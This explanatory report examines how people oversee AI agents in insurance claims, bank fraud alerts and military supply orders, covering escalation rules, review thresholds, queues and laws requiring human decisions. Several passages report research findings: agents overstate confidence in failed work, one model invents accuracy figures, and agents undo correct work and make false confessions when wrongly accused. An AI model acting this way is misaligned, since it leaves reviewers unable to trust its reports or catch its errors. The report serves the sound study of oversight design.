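# Human Oversight of AI Agents in Health Claims, Finance and Defence Logistics

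## How human review of AI agents is arranged

Human oversight of AI agents is the practice of having people approve, check, correct or stop the work of software that acts on an organisation's behalf. Health insurers, banks and military supply organisations handle more cases than their staff could read individually, so they let software finish the routine ones and send the rest to people. This practice predates the current wave of AI. KFF, a US health policy research group, reports in its brief *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that insurers have for some time used decision trees to approve treatments. Newer systems can do much more between human decisions.

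### Fixed rules, predictive scores and agents

A fixed rule is an if-then instruction written by a person, such as "if the patient has a certain diagnosis, approve the test." Anyone with access can read it, and the same input always produces the same output. Such rules are still the most common automation in Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress by its Medicaid advisory commission, MACPAC.

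A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to produce a forecast, often a score such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. The score has no effect until a person acts on it or a rule triggers an action. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the US military, has a tool that uses vendors' behaviour, past performance and patterns of fraud to identify those who might sell it counterfeit or overpriced items.

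An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and acts in other systems, for instance by paying a claim or placing an order. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no agreed definition, but that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a user's goal. In most current agents, a language model chooses the steps and ordinary software tools carry them out. IMDA distinguishes what an agent can do (its action-space) from how freely it decides what to do (its autonomy). An agent that can only read claims files has a small action-space, however freely it plans. An agent that issues payments by a strict procedure has little autonomy but can still do considerable damage.

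Engineers call the software around the model a harness. It orders the steps, limits the tools and logs what happens. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build agents, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) list human approval gates as an element of harness design. If the harness blocks a payment until someone approves it, the model cannot override the block whatever text it produces, whereas a written instruction telling the model to ask first may fail. For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends safeguards built into the harness.

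Agents also change the reviewer's job. A reviewer checking a risk score has one output to assess. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent produces a stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read it, and that an early mistake can carry through every later step. In practice, most business deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy. Rules and scores have been in use much longer than agents, and much of the evidence on human review concerns them.

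### A prior authorization request

In prior authorization, an insurer decides before treatment whether to cover it. Claims review usually comes after the care and settles whether and how much the insurer pays. When a doctor wants a scan of a patient's knee, for example, her office first has to find out whether the insurer requires authorization. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, has begun to automate that lookup with data from three insurers, so that care needing no authorization can start at once. In Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026), an Epic product employee described the aim as being able to "remove humans out of the prior authorization request process".

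If the scan needs authorization, the office sends the diagnosis and clinical notes, perhaps with a letter drafted by generative AI. The insurer's software converts the submission into structured data and compares it with the coverage criteria. It then approves the request or refers it to a clinician. MACPAC notes that vendors have reported a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases. A request that the software approves by itself is called an auto-cleared case, and nobody at the insurer has looked at it. A request that the software is not allowed or not able to complete alone is called an exception and goes to a person.

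That person can approve the request, ask for more documents, grant less than the doctor asked for, or refuse. A refusal, usually for lack of medical necessity, is called an adverse determination. The states and insurers that MACPAC interviewed said their software never issues one. However, one state's system does automatically reject requests for administrative reasons, such as missing information, and directs the provider to resubmit.

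A wrong approval costs the insurer money, and ultimately the people whose premiums or taxes fund it, while the patient bears the consequences of a wrong refusal. In a Commonwealth Fund survey of working-age Americans with private insurance, reported by the magazine POZ, 41 percent of those who had experienced a prior authorization denial said that it delayed care, and more than a quarter said that the health problem got worse. These figures cover all denials, whether right or wrong, automated or not. When software may approve and only people may refuse, the reviewer can catch a wrongful refusal but doesn't see a wrongful approval. Referral to a reviewer also takes time, up to seven days under the new federal limit for Medicaid managed care plans.

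### A suspicious-payment alert

Suppose a bank customer orders a large transfer to a foreign account she has never paid before. The bank's software checks the order against fixed rules on amount, destination and new payees, and usually computes a score from her earlier payments and from known frauds. If the score is below a set threshold, the bank sends the money within seconds and no employee sees the order. Otherwise, the software opens an alert and may hold the payment. Banks often check for money laundering afterwards, because the pattern may be visible only across many transfers.

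An analyst reviewing a bank alert reads the account history, may phone the customer, and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who considers whether the bank should report the matter to the authorities. An AI agent can take over collecting the history, looking up the payee and writing a summary, and can propose that the analyst close the alert. Letting the agent close alerts itself is a larger step, because the analyst then sees only the alerts the agent leaves open, and the bank's records don't show which alerts were closed wrongly.

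A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and delays the customer's payment or temporarily locks her out of her account. When a fraud is missed, the victim loses the money unless the bank refunds it. Missed laundering harms people outside the transaction, and the bank risks a penalty. Payments are also hard to undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an analysis of how European rules apply to agents, lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions for which checking afterwards may not be enough.

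### A spare-parts order

In defence logistics, people enter the process at the start. When a truck's pump fails, the unit that owns the truck submits a requisition, the military term for a supply order, and gives it an urgency code. Code A means that the unit cannot perform its mission without the part, or will be unable to within 15 days (20 outside the continental United States). Code B means that the unit can still operate, but with impaired capability, and code C covers routine repair and restocking. The code and the unit's rank on a five-level scale together determine the order's priority number, which runs from 01 (a code A order from a top-ranked unit) to 15 (routine restocking by a unit of the lowest rank).

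Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Requisitioning* (2025), a chapter of the US military's supply manual, commanders must personally review every code A requirement and designate reviewers in writing for code B. Software then checks whether the unit is entitled to the priority numbers reserved for the highest-ranked forces. It lists suspect orders for managers or, where the service concerned allows, downgrades them automatically.

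If the part is not in stock, the agency has to buy it. In Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025), its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said the agency handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day. He said the next step was to keep orders moving without the system "having to kick out for a human to go and fix it". The orders it kicks out are exceptions in the sense used above. His account does not indicate that the system is an AI agent, and he stressed the agency's preference for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Roberts wants AI to enable decisions rather than make them.

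If an order's priority is too low, or the order stalls, the truck stays out of action. If the priority is too high, the order may take a scarce part from another unit, which has no way of knowing why its order is late. Delays are common even without AI. The U.S. Army's *Using GCSS-Army to Address the Challenge of Long Lead Time Parts* describes units that allowed up to two weeks for an order to clear the release steps in the Army's logistics software, reach a supplier and get an estimated shipping date. Some orders stayed at one status code for weeks.

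### Four forms of oversight

The strictest form is approval before action, also called a human in the loop, in which nothing takes effect until a person approves or decides. The commander's review of a code A order and the clinician's decision to refuse a scan both work this way. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software design, describes how this works for an agent. The system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that the agent meanwhile continue with every step that does not depend on the paused one, so that organisations have less reason to cut back on review to save time.

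People cannot give prior approval for each action when agents run long chains of them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. The report cites warnings from the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity about approval fatigue, in which users who get repeated confirmation requests start to approve them without looking.

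Review after action avoids the queue because the system acts first and a person later checks all or a sample of its decisions. This works for overpaid claims, which the insurer can try to recover, but is poorly suited to completed bank transfers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, calls it notification rather than control when an agent consults someone only after taking an irreversible step.

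Escalation of selected cases lies between the two, and all three settings use some version of it. An escalation rule decides which cases go to a person as exceptions and lets the rest through. IMDA suggests four triggers: high stakes, irreversibility, limits that users set for themselves, and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Escalation saves more labour than any other form of review in which a person still sees individual cases, but an error that resembles a routine case never reaches the reviewer.

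In the last form, known as a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in or stop it. The Singapore report recommends that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, through controls that the agent cannot tamper with. It describes an IBM scheme that first slows the agent's use of its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, questions how far this can work, because agents may act too fast and in too great numbers for anyone to follow, and some actions may be impossible to undo. The paper adds that close oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using an agent.

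*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, also found four kinds of oversight work, but two of them, setting the agent's limits and drafting a plan with it, take place before the agent starts. Developers often do all of this work themselves, whereas in an insurer or a bank the person who sets the limits rarely also reads the exceptions.

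### Reviewers, validators and managers

The case reviewer decides on a single scan, alert or order. Other people choose what the agent may do, write the escalation rule and validate the system. Validation means that people who did not build the system test whether it works for its intended use, both before and during that use. PwC Singapore, a case study in IMDA's framework, splits the work four ways for an agent that drafts internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, an engineering group builds and monitors the agent, and subject specialists approve each draft.

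Reviewing individual cases and monitoring overall outcomes are both necessary. A beneficiary advocate told MACPAC about a coding error in one state's algorithm that led to large numbers of people being denied care. A reviewer looking at a single file might have seen only a plausible refusal, but comparing thousands of outcomes could have revealed the error. Individual review is still needed because a system that is very accurate on average can be wrong about a particular patient.

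### Presence and control

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the Singapore government's announcement of the IMDA framework, defines it as over-trust in an automated system because it has performed reliably in the past. On that account, the bias grows as the system improves, so a reviewer who has agreed with 99 sound recommendations is more likely to accept a bad hundredth one. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system does, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails.

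Having a human in the process is weak evidence of control. A clinician who sees a two-line summary and a recommendation to refuse a claim, with a long queue of other cases waiting, satisfies the formal requirement but may have no real means of disagreeing. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of agent designs, lists what a reviewer needs: the relevant evidence, the proposed action, the remaining doubts, and the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. Reviewers also need time and subject knowledge, which are not on that list.

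IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, since a low override rate or very quick decisions may point to rubber-stamping. Both signs are ambiguous, because reviewers also seldom override an agent that is seldom wrong, and easy cases take little time. To distinguish a good agent from an inattentive reviewer, someone has to establish independently which decisions were wrong.

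The detection rate is the share of the system's errors in reviewed cases that reviewers correct. Residual error consists of the errors that reviewers miss, those in auto-cleared cases that they never see, and those that they add by overruling correct decisions. The detection rate can therefore be high while residual error remains large, if most errors are in cases that nobody reviews. Any reduction in errors has to be weighed against the reviewers' wages and the time that the patient, the bank customer or the unit with the broken truck spends waiting.

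## How exceptions are chosen: models and arithmetic

An escalation rule has to pick out the cases worth reviewing before anyone knows which decisions are wrong. It can select cases at random or based on the system's confidence, whether the action can be undone, the money at stake, or the legal category of the decision. Each method misses different errors. The number of cases sent to reviewers also affects how well they can check each one.

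### Rules and the errors they miss

A confidence rule sends a case to a person when the system's estimate that it is right falls below a set level. This works if errors cluster among the cases the system rates as doubtful, but it misses errors made with high confidence. For example, a claims agent that misreads a diagnosis code may apply the coverage criteria correctly to the wrong diagnosis and report high confidence.

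*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in AI agents that write software. The researchers gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models, then asked another agent built on the same model to estimate the chance that the finished work was correct. The agents succeeded on 22 to 35 percent of the tasks, but the estimates averaged 61 to 77 percent. Among failed tasks, 72 percent of the estimates were 0.7 or higher, so a rule that accepted everything rated at least 0.7 would have let most failures through. When the researchers told the checking agent to look for bugs, 45 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were that high. The tasks were much harder than routine claims, and the figures may not carry over to insurance or banking. Still, they show that a model's rating of its own work can be a poor guide to which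 work needs checking.

An irreversibility rule is based on how hard an error would be to repair, regardless of how likely the error is. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, from reading data to sending information to outsiders. It counts an action as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A completed bank transfer fails this test because someone else has the money. A refused scan looks reversible because a clerk can change its status back in the insurer's records, but that doesn't undo the weeks the patient waited.

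Deciding which actions are reversible takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own draft labels for 481 software tools with labels derived from the tools' built-in safety hints, and the two sets differed for 24.5 percent of the tools. When one of them reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, his ratings matched the draft labels for only half, and most of his other ratings were stricter. Nobody has established the correct labels, so neither figure is an error rate. The rule can also produce many approval requests. It would have produced about 1.6 per run in recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs.

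A gate on irreversible actions can still limit damage from errors it does not prevent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined agents that undo correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. The researchers blocked destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Harmful over-corrections fell by about 72 percent, although the agents still made many false confessions.

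A money rule sends every case above a certain amount to a person. It is easy to write and audit, but a fraudster who learns the limit can split a payment to stay below it. Reviewers also never see an error repeated across thousands of claims below the limit. Price can also be a poor measure of harm, as when a cheap part keeps a truck out of action.

Legal-category rules reserve certain decisions for people, such as refusals on medical grounds, however accurate the software is. Errors outside the category, including wrong approvals, go unreviewed. The rules also depend heavily on how the software classifies a case. If it rejects a complete request as missing a document, it may treat the rejection as administrative, and no clinician reviews it.

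Random selection finds errors only as often as they occur, so if 2 percent of decisions are wrong, about 98 of every 100 reviews go to correct ones. It is mainly useful for estimating how many errors the other rules miss, which reviewers can do by checking a random sample of auto-cleared cases.

An organisation can combine these rules and escalate a case when any of them applies. This covers more kinds of error, but the number of escalated cases grows quickly. Three independent rules that each select 5 percent of cases together select about 14 percent.

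### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 5 percent of the decisions it gives a 5 percent chance of error turn out wrong. Choosing exceptions also requires discrimination, the ability to give wrong decisions higher risk estimates than right ones. A claims system that reports a 2 percent risk of error for every claim is calibrated if 2 percent of its decisions are wrong, but its estimates are useless for deciding which claims to review.

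The coding agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were poor both at estimating how often they succeeded and at ranking successful tasks above failed ones. For one model, a standard statistical correction almost removed the gap between estimated and actual success, but such a correction doesn't change the ranking. The ranking was close to chance. Given one successful and one failed task, the ordinary checking agents rated the successful one higher only 51 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the model.

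In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested the choice to escalate more directly. They gave eight language models recorded cases, including loan applications, hotel bookings and online comments. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. These were single decisions, whereas an agent carries out longer chains of steps.

The models had very different thresholds for escalating a case. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini escalated half the cases at an accuracy of about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half at 91 percent. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so an organisation that replaces one model with another may change its escalation rule without meaning to. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.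 Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80 percent was close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but its estimates were 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

Some models chose better between acting and escalating when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told them that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation and gave them more room to reason. The share of correct choices rose from 62 to 79 percent for one model and from 65 to 87 percent for another. Training one model to work out the expected costs step by step raised its share to 100 percent, even on a kind of case left out of the training. However, the researchers supplied the accuracy figure for each case. Without it, the model produced made-up figures and its share fell to about 84 percent.

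To get that estimate, an organisation has to check past decisions. It takes about 1,500 checked claims to establish that a group of claims has an error rate of 4 percent, give or take one percentage point. Some outcomes never become known. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that when a purchase is declined, no one learns whether it was fraudulent. An insurer that refuses a scan likewise doesn't learn what the scan would have shown.

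### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the organisation has a sound estimate of risk. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, L the loss from an uncorrected error, and c the cost of a review. Let d be the detection rate, f the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse, and M the loss from such a reversal.

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With a review, the organisation pays c, loses L if the agent is wrong and the reviewer misses it, and loses M if the agent is right and the reviewer overrules it. The expected cost is therefore

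c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fM

Review is worthwhile when this is less than pL. Rearranging the inequality gives p(dL + fM) > c + fM, so the system should escalate when

**p > (c + fM) / (dL + fM)**

If a review costs $20, either kind of error costs $2,000, and reviewers detect 70 percent of errors but reverse 2 percent of correct decisions, the threshold is 60/1,440, or about 4.2 percent. If the detection rate is 35 percent, the threshold rises to 60/740, or about 8.1 percent. Reviewers who detect fewer errors should see fewer cases, because each review prevents fewer errors on average. All these values are assumptions, and detection rates have to come from experiments or from tests with planted errors.

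Wrongful reversals raise the threshold more than the reviewer's time does. They account for $40 of the $60 in the numerator, so the threshold would still be 2.8 percent if reviews were free. Below 2.8 percent, reviewers add more errors than they remove.

Some published rules leave out reviewer error. In the model by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, escalation has a labour cost but always leads to the right answer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies content moderation by language models, also counts every error sent to a reviewer as caught. Setting d to 1 and f to 0 reduces the threshold to c/L, or 1 percent with the same costs. An organisation that used this simpler rule with the imperfect reviewers above would escalate many cases in which review does more harm than good.

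Higher stakes justify more review only up to a point. If both kinds of error cost $200, the threshold for review is 16.7 percent, and if both cost $20,000, it is 2.9 percent. As long as the two losses are equal, it never falls below 2.8 percent, because raising the stakes also makes a wrongful reversal more expensive. The threshold can be much lower when the losses are unequal. If a wrongly refused treatment costs the patient the equivalent of $20,000 and wrongly overturning a sound refusal costs the insurer $2,000, the threshold for reviewing a proposed refusal is about 0.4 percent. This supports sending nearly all proposed refusals to a person, even if the software is usually right.

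### Learning to defer

The formula uses one detection rate for every case and reviewer, but a nurse might be better than the software at interpreting incomplete clinical notes and worse at checking billing codes. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, trains a system to decide case by case whether a person should take over. Most of this research concerns predictive models rather than agents.

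*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. In 2018, Madras and colleagues added a model of the person who takes over. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag derived a training objective that a computer can optimise and whose best solution is also the best deferral rule.

The system has two parts. A classifier predicts the answer for a case x, and a component called the rejector decides whether to use that prediction or ask the person. Training penalises the classifier's mistakes on cases the system keeps and the person's mistakes on cases it hands over. The best policy is to defer when

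P(person is right | x) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right | x)

When the decision is yes-or-no, reviews are free and both kinds of error are equally serious, this is the same as the threshold formula, which then reduces to f/(d + f). Learning to defer adds a way to estimate how good the reviewer is on each kind of case.

Developers can train the classifier and the rejector together, or add a deferral rule to a finished model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) calls these one-stage and two-stage methods. The two-stage approach suits a bank or an insurer that buys a model it cannot retrain. With either method, the person has to add something to the decision. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that a person can outperform an ideal predictor only by using information that the predictor lacks. Real models fall short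 of that ideal, but a reviewer who can phone the doctor still has more to contribute than one who sees only the agent's inputs.

Training such a system requires many human decisions on cases with known outcomes, and this data is scarce. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on fraud alerts, therefore contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. Methods that do well on it have not yet been shown to work with real analysts.

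Basic versions of the method also ignore workload. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* observes that if one fraud analyst is better than all her colleagues, the system will assign her every case, when she should handle only the hardest. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses this by limiting how many cases each analyst receives in a batch. A predictive model first raises the alerts, and the system then distributes them.

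People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly identified 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7 percent in the late morning. A tired claims reviewer might similarly reverse more correct decisions. If f rises from 2 to 3 percent in the calculation above, the threshold rises from 4.2 to 5.5 percent. Mou and colleagues' system adjusts which cases it defers according to the person's recent record, and it outperformed standard methods in tests with simulated experts. Insurers would find this system harder to use because they may not learn for months whether a reviewer was right.

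### An invented example: 10,000 claims a day

Suppose an insurer's AI agent decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 200 of them wrong. Its escalation rule sends 1,000 claims to reviewers, including 120 of the errors. The rule works fairly well, because the agent got 12 percent of the escalated claims wrong, compared with less than 1 percent of the others.

At a detection rate of 70 percent, reviewers correct 84 errors and miss 36. Another 80 are in auto-cleared claims, so 116 of the agent's errors remain. The reviewers also reverse 2 percent of the 880 correct decisions they see, adding about 18 errors. That leaves about 134 wrong decisions for the day, a third fewer than without review. Even perfect reviewers would leave the 80 errors in auto-cleared claims, because they never see those claims.

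At the costs used in the threshold calculation, the reviewers prevent $168,000 in losses a day, cause about $35,000 in losses and cost $20,000. The net benefit is about $113,000 a day, or $113 per reviewed claim. If the detection rate were 35 percent, the net benefit would fall to about $29,000 a day.

Ten reviewers working eight hours without breaks have 4,800 minutes between them, or 4.8 minutes a claim. In that time, a reviewer has to open the file, read the notes, compare them with the coverage criteria and record a decision. At $20 a review, each reviewer costs $250 an hour, so the example assumes expensive reviewers, such as physicians.

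Now suppose the insurer lowers its threshold and escalates 2,000 claims. The additional 1,000 are less risky and contain 30 errors. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they can halve the time they spend on each claim or let a queue build up.

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model the chance of missing an error as falling exponentially with review time, towards a minimum that further checking cannot reduce. If that minimum is zero and 4.8 minutes of review catches 70 percent of errors, 2.4 minutes catches about 45 percent. The table applies these rates, with wrongful reversals held at 2 percent.

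| Claims reviewed per day | Errors among them | Detection rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 chosen by the rule, 10 reviewers | 120 | 70% | 84 | 18 | 134 |
| 1,000 chosen at random, 10 reviewers | 20 | 70% | 14 | 20 | 206 |
| 2,000 chosen by the rule, 20 reviewers | 150 | 70% | 105 | 37 | 132 |
| 2,000 chosen by the rule, 10 reviewers | 150 | 45% | 68 | 37 | 169 |

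Doubling the escalations without adding staff leaves 35 more wrong decisions, because reviewers correct fewer errors even though they see more. If halving the time per claim also halved the detection rate, to 35 percent, about 185 wrong decisions would remain. Doubling the staff as well barely helps, because the additional claims have an error rate of 3 percent, below the 4.2 percent threshold. Selecting claims at random leaves slightly more wrong decisions than no review.

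If reviewers keep spending 4.8 minutes on each claim, claims wait longer for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing institutions' review capacity, calculates each period's backlog by adding new work to the old backlog and subtracting what reviewers can complete. In the example, 160 hours of work arrive each day and reviewers complete 80. After five working days, 5,000 claims are waiting, and a new one takes a full working week to reach a reviewer. For prior authorization requests in Medicaid managed care, that wait alone would use up the seven-day federal limit.

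Even the original 1,000 claims use all of the reviewers' capacity. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, cases arrive at irregular times and the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. This factor is 4 at 80 percent, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent, and at full capacity the queue grows without limit. Missed errors add to the load when they return to the same team as complaints or appeals. The model also implies that busy reviewers have good reason to check only the riskiest outputs and spend less time on those, since every minute on one case delays all the others. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that even conscientious reviewers may check less under pressure.

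*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) replaces the fixed threshold with a rule that considers this congestion when deciding whether to send a case to a person. OpenTable already does something similar. It can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight, according to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026). Sending fewer cases to people shortens the queue, but it leaves some errors among the automatically cleared cases, where reviewers' records won't show them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. Above that limit, the organisation has to slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, which makes the shortage visible to managers.

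### What an exception must carry

A reviewer with less than five minutes per claim does not have time to spend three of them finding out why the claim was escalated. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists what an escalation should include: the person who decides, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, a recommendation, the reason the system cannot decide, what work it has paused, and what will restart that work. The list draws mainly on experience in software development, but most of it applies equally to a claim or a payment. Where delay harms someone, the exception also needs a deadline and a default action.

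The paused state shows the reviewer what the agent has already done and what it is holding back. For example, a bank's agent may have put a hold on one transfer while other payments from the same account continue. The approval should apply only to the case as the reviewer saw it. If the amount or the payee changes while the case is waiting, the system should reject the old approval and request a new one.

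The evidence has to include the original documents, or at least direct links to the relevant passages. As Jarmak points out, a reviewer who receives only a risk score must either repeat the investigation or trust the score. The reason for escalation should also be specific. A fraud analyst can work out what to check much more easily from "first payment to this account, eight times the customer's usual amount" than from "high risk".

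A deadline lets the organisation put urgent cases first but does not settle the order by itself. Wang and colleagues proved that when several agents share one person's attention, no ranking that scores each case separately is always optimal. Which question the person should answer first depends on what else is waiting. In simulations, their method of comparing cases in pairs cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent relative to three common rules. They assumed that the person always answers correctly.

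### If nobody answers

When the deadline passes, the system can approve the action, refuse it or continue to wait. Suppose the agent proposes to approve each of the 1,000 escalated claims in the example, with a 12 percent chance of being wrong. Approving by default has an expected loss of $240 per claim, compared with $1,760 for refusing. Waiting for a review lowers the expected loss to about $127, before counting the delay, so waiting is better than approving only if the delay costs less than $113. If each day costs the patient the equivalent of $25, waiting is no longer better after about four and a half days.

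Approval by default suits cases in which delay is harmful and a wrong approval does little harm or is easy to correct. It protects patients from an insurer's staff shortage. But understaffing can then turn human review into automatic approval, which anyone able to flood the queue can exploit. Approval by default is a poor choice for a suspicious bank transfer, because the money may be gone before an analyst opens the alert.

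Refusal by default protects the organisation's money, but the applicant suffers for the organisation's delay. In a bank, this may be tolerable if the customer can quickly confirm the payment and submit it again. In health insurance, it defeats the purpose of reserving refusals for clinicians, since no clinician has made the decision. It also gives the insurer a financial reason to leave cases unreviewed.

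Waiting keeps both options open, but a patient who needs urgent treatment goes without it in the meantime, possibly with no formal decision to appeal. Sometimes the agent can end the wait itself. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent keeps looking for missing information after it has asked a person, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. An insurer's agent that finds a missing X-ray report could also withdraw its question, freeing the reviewer for another case.

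Before any default takes effect, the system can pass the case to a second reviewer or a supervisor. Some emergencies will still justify acting without the usual review, such as when a unit needs a part immediately. Jarmak recommends recording who authorised such a bypass, why, how far it extends, what evidence was available and what follow-up is due. Cases decided by a timeout need equally clear records. No person has reviewed them, so the organisation should count them as auto-cleared, even though they spent days in a reviewer's queue.

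## Laws that require a human decision

An organisation cannot always set its escalation threshold by cost, because the law may require a person to decide. Legal texts state an organisation's duties but don't record how long a clinician looks at a file or how often she disagrees with the software. Most of these laws don't distinguish between fixed rules, predictive scores and AI agents. California's, for example, covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". These laws don't cover military supply orders, which fall under military policy.

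### Medicare Advantage and Medicaid

Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage of Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. These insurers must base every decision about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued a memo on this rule in February 2024. According to a summary by the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, insurers may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions, but an algorithm breaks the rule if it relies on a larger data set instead of the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes.

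If an insurer expects to refuse all or part of a request as not medically necessary, a separate rule requires a physician or other suitable professional to review the decision before the insurer issues it. The text in FindLaw's *Organization determinations* requires this reviewer to hold a current, unrestricted licence and to know Medicare's coverage criteria. An insurer can obey this rule and still fail to consider the individual, as when a physician signs a refusal based only on the average recovery time of similar patients. Even if software weighs every detail of a patient's record, the insurer still needs this review before it issues such a refusal.

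CMS has since left these rules largely unchanged. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that the agency declined to add further AI safeguards in its Medicare Advantage rule for 2026. WISeR, a federal pilot that uses AI for prior authorization in traditional Medicare, has its own clinician rule.

Medicaid's rule for managed care plans is less specific. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires that "an individual who has appropriate expertise" make any decision to refuse a service or grant less than the doctor requested. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) required "a health care professional" with clinical expertise in treating the patient's condition. The current wording also covers long-term support, for which the right expert may not be a clinician, but it does less to ensure that a clinician decides on medical treatment.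 "An individual" seems to exclude software, although KFF notes that the rule does not explicitly address AI. An AI agent could gather the file, apply the criteria and draft the refusal, and a qualified employee could arguably satisfy the rule by adopting the draft.

### State laws

California's SB 1120 is among the most detailed of these laws. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. A refusal sent to the doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The state can inspect the software and fine a health plan for each failure. The section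 does not define "delay", so it is unclear whether software delays care when it sends a request to a queue that takes four days to clear.

Even when an insurer uses an automated process, the Illinois General Assembly's *Health care services appeals, complaints, and external independent reviews* requires that "only a clinical peer makes any adverse determination based on medical necessity". If the patient appeals, a clinical peer who had no part in the first decision must review the case.

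In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* prohibited insurers' reviewers from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The state insurance commissioner may inspect such systems at any time. An earlier version of the bill would also have prohibited using these systems to suggest, recommend or assist in a refusal. Because legislators removed those verbs, an insurer can argue that software may recommend a refusal to a physician. A patient could answer that a recommendation the physician simply accepts has "partly" made the decision. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes the law as prohibiting automated refusals "without human oversight", but the enacted text contains no such qualification.

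Alabama's SB 63, in effect since October 2026, is closer to the Medicare Advantage rules. Insurers must base AI-assisted decisions on the patient's history and circumstances, and must certify to the state every year that their AI does not rely on group data, does not discriminate and is periodically checked for accuracy (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) lists the law among those that prohibit refusals by AI without human review.

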